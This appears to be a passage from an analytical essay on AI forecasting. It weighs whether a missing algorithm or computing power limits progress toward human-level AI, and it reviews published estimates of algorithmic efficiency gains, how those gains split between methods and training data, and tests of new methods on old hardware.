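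But the objection concerns the computation needed to find the algorithm. If evolution's search is the right comparison, finding the algorithm may take an enormous amount of computation, but it would still run on existing machines once somebody had it. Evolution also searched inefficiently. Most of those 10³⁵ FLOP went into people's ordinary lives, and little information from each life affected natural selection beyond the number of descendants it left. Researchers, by contrast, can find out why a design failed and change that part on purpose.

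Another version of the objection compares an LLM's initial training to evolution, and only its later learning to a lifetime. The 500-fold surplus would then disappear, because the largest training run is tiny compared with evolution. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* describes this sort of analogy as "seat-of-the-pants speculation". The analogy is loose, since initial training teaches a model facts about history and chemistry, which nobody inherits.

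### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for renting graphics chips, argues that other designs can't improve much on the brain's efficiency. The brain is about a million times slower than a digital computer, but he thinks this slowness suits its small energy supply because it lets the brain make full use of an enormous memory. He concludes that an AI on ordinary hardware couldn't become many orders of magnitude more efficient just by rewriting its own software. He also says he correctly predicted that AGI would need about as much training computation as a brain uses.

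Cannell's critics on the forum LessWrong replied that a machine doesn't have to be efficient to be powerful, because a data centre can be as big as a factory and draw power from the grid, whereas a skull has to fit through the birth canal. Cannell answers that building more hardware is too slow to produce the sudden self-improvement he was arguing against.

Another critic objected that evolution made the brain efficient only at what mattered to survival. If someone takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, their brain uses 6,000 joules at 20 watts, while a chip needs less than a millionth of a joule. Even if brain cells use energy very efficiently, the method they carry out may take far more steps than necessary. The objection is weaker for vision and movement, which evolution had much longer to improve.

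Cannell's argument does little to weaken the view that an algorithm is missing. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, an algorithm no better than the brain's would need only a 500th of the computation used in the largest training run. The argument matters more if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, because such an algorithm would then need a fifth of the computation used in that run.

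### How researchers measure better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a certain score took 10²² FLOP in 2020 and 10²¹ in 2022, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this idea to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law like Chinchilla's, but treated each year's improvements as if they gave a model more parameters and more text. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of roughly 3 times a year (2^(12/8)). Even so, they found that growth in computing power had contributed more than better algorithms to the overall improvement.

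*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, puts models that took different tests on a common scale. On this scale, capability rises by 0.168 units when the natural logarithm of training computation rises by 1, and better methods add about 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods therefore raises capability as much as training with about 6 times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)).

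The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls after some model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with the least computation at the time. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

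The individual lines ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and a critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also blamed two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, for the high average. When Scher left both out, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim about the two models. But Scher agreed that later models might score well partly because companies had trained them with the tests in mind. Catch-up is also easier than progress at the frontier, because a company can train a small model on the output of a large one.

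Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, gives his own best guess about algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He adds that it might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (recalculated later) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
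| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (around an overall guess of 20) |
| Anson Ho | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three published figures of 3 to 4 times a year, two describe the cost of training models and the third describes the cost of using them, so their similarity doesn't show that they agree.

The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the target. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of computation to get 80% of answers right and can never exceed 90%. A new method needs 50 units for 80% and 200 for 95%. The new method is twice as efficient if the target is 80%, but infinitely more efficient if it is 95%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out this problem in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the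 computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen by a factor of 44. Hernandez and Brown warn that this figure may greatly understate progress, because it leaves out the work that made an ability possible at all. If general world-modelling needs a new algorithm, this kind of measure would miss that algorithm's most important contribution.

### Better algorithms or better text?

Most of these estimates combine the gains from better algorithms with those from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two by training small models with different combinations of methods and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the computation, while switching from the oldest methods to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the computation.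 They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

Most of the collections came from the same archive of web pages, so this result doesn't show that new observations were the main cause. The improvement was informational in a third sense, because researchers had become better at choosing which pages to keep.

Patel and Han also think the small scale of their experiment may exaggerate the importance of data. A small model has little capacity, so it needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. They suspect that better methods helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which a test on small models can't measure.

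### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. Ho and colleagues' rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together made a model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older LSTM network, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total gain to about 76 times.

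They then found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, from about 8 times for an easy target to 29 times for a harder one. They estimate that it was about 77 times at the scale of 2017, and that at the scale of 2023, the switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. These multiply to roughly 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The first two changes account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88%.

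On this account, companies made steady yearly gains without a steady supply of new ideas, because they got more out of two good ones as they bought more computing power. The measured rate of progress also depends on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate against that baseline is zero.

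The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 estimate applies to a scale more than 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the trend would change the figure greatly. The figure also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Ho finds the argument fairly persuasive but notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily.

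### Why the two causes are hard to separate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately extreme formula. Capability equals the amount of training computation, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithm, *A*. Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 10, giving a capability of 100, and both eventually rise to 1,000.

| Change | Capability |
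|---|---|
| None | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Better algorithm only | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| More computation only | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 |
| Both | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 |

If the extra computing power comes first, it multiplies capability by 100, and the better algorithm then multiplies it by another 100. If the algorithm comes first, it has no effect on its own, and the computing power then appears responsible for the whole 10,000-fold increase. The final capability is the same in either order, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

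Searching for better algorithms also takes computing power. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. Other ideas can work only in large models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers with little computing power would reject them.

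Experiments that use as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime have become affordable only recently. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Carlsmith's figure for a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. Researchers' failure to find the brain's algorithm so far is therefore only weak evidence that it will be hard to find.

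*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because their computers were getting more powerful. If computers had stopped improving in 2012, researchers might have found better methods for less powerful ones.

### Could a network of 1995 have found it?

In a forum debate about general intelligence, one participant argued that a general problem-solving algorithm is useful only above a certain size, because a specialised trick takes less computation on a simple problem. If the general algorithm worked well on small machines, the participant reasoned, the neural networks of 1995 would have learned it, since it would have helped with every task. Programmers would also have discovered it by hand, and would now use the same code for calculators, sorting and image recognition. They use different code for each, so the participant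 concluded that general intelligence needs a large world model and many rules of thumb to work on.

Given the rules of noughts and crosses, such an algorithm would work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a round, as a person who has forgotten the game can. But that person already understands lines, turns and blocking, and a small network in 1995 lacked that knowledge.

The other participant agreed that general methods are inefficient on small problems but denied that a general method is still missing. AIXI is perfectly general, and practical approximations of it haven't beaten ordinary methods. On this view, people's advantage over other animals comes from language and culture, not from a better algorithm.

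The argument about 1995 is good evidence that training a small network wouldn't have produced a general algorithm by accident. It is weaker evidence about what a computer of that time could have run, because a person might design a method that no small network would learn.

### New methods on old hardware

Researchers could better separate the effects of algorithms and hardware by running new methods on old computers and old methods on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who used programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Programs from 2019 on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware in that field.

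The evidence for neural networks is less complete. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept its original size but updated its training methods, which cut its errors by 60%. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain hardware makes in ten years if its performance doubles every two years.

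These tests can only measure algorithms that people already have. To show that the missing piece was an algorithm, someone would have to find one that could have worked on older computers. If a new method running on a computer from 2015 could learn a series of unfamiliar games and practical skills from about as much experience as a person needs, hardware couldn't have been the obstacle since 2015. If the method failed on that computer but succeeded with the same data in a modern data centre, both the new algorithm and the additional computing power would have been necessary. Vakde's small transformer for ARC puzzles is a modest step towards such a test, but it learned only one kind of puzzle.
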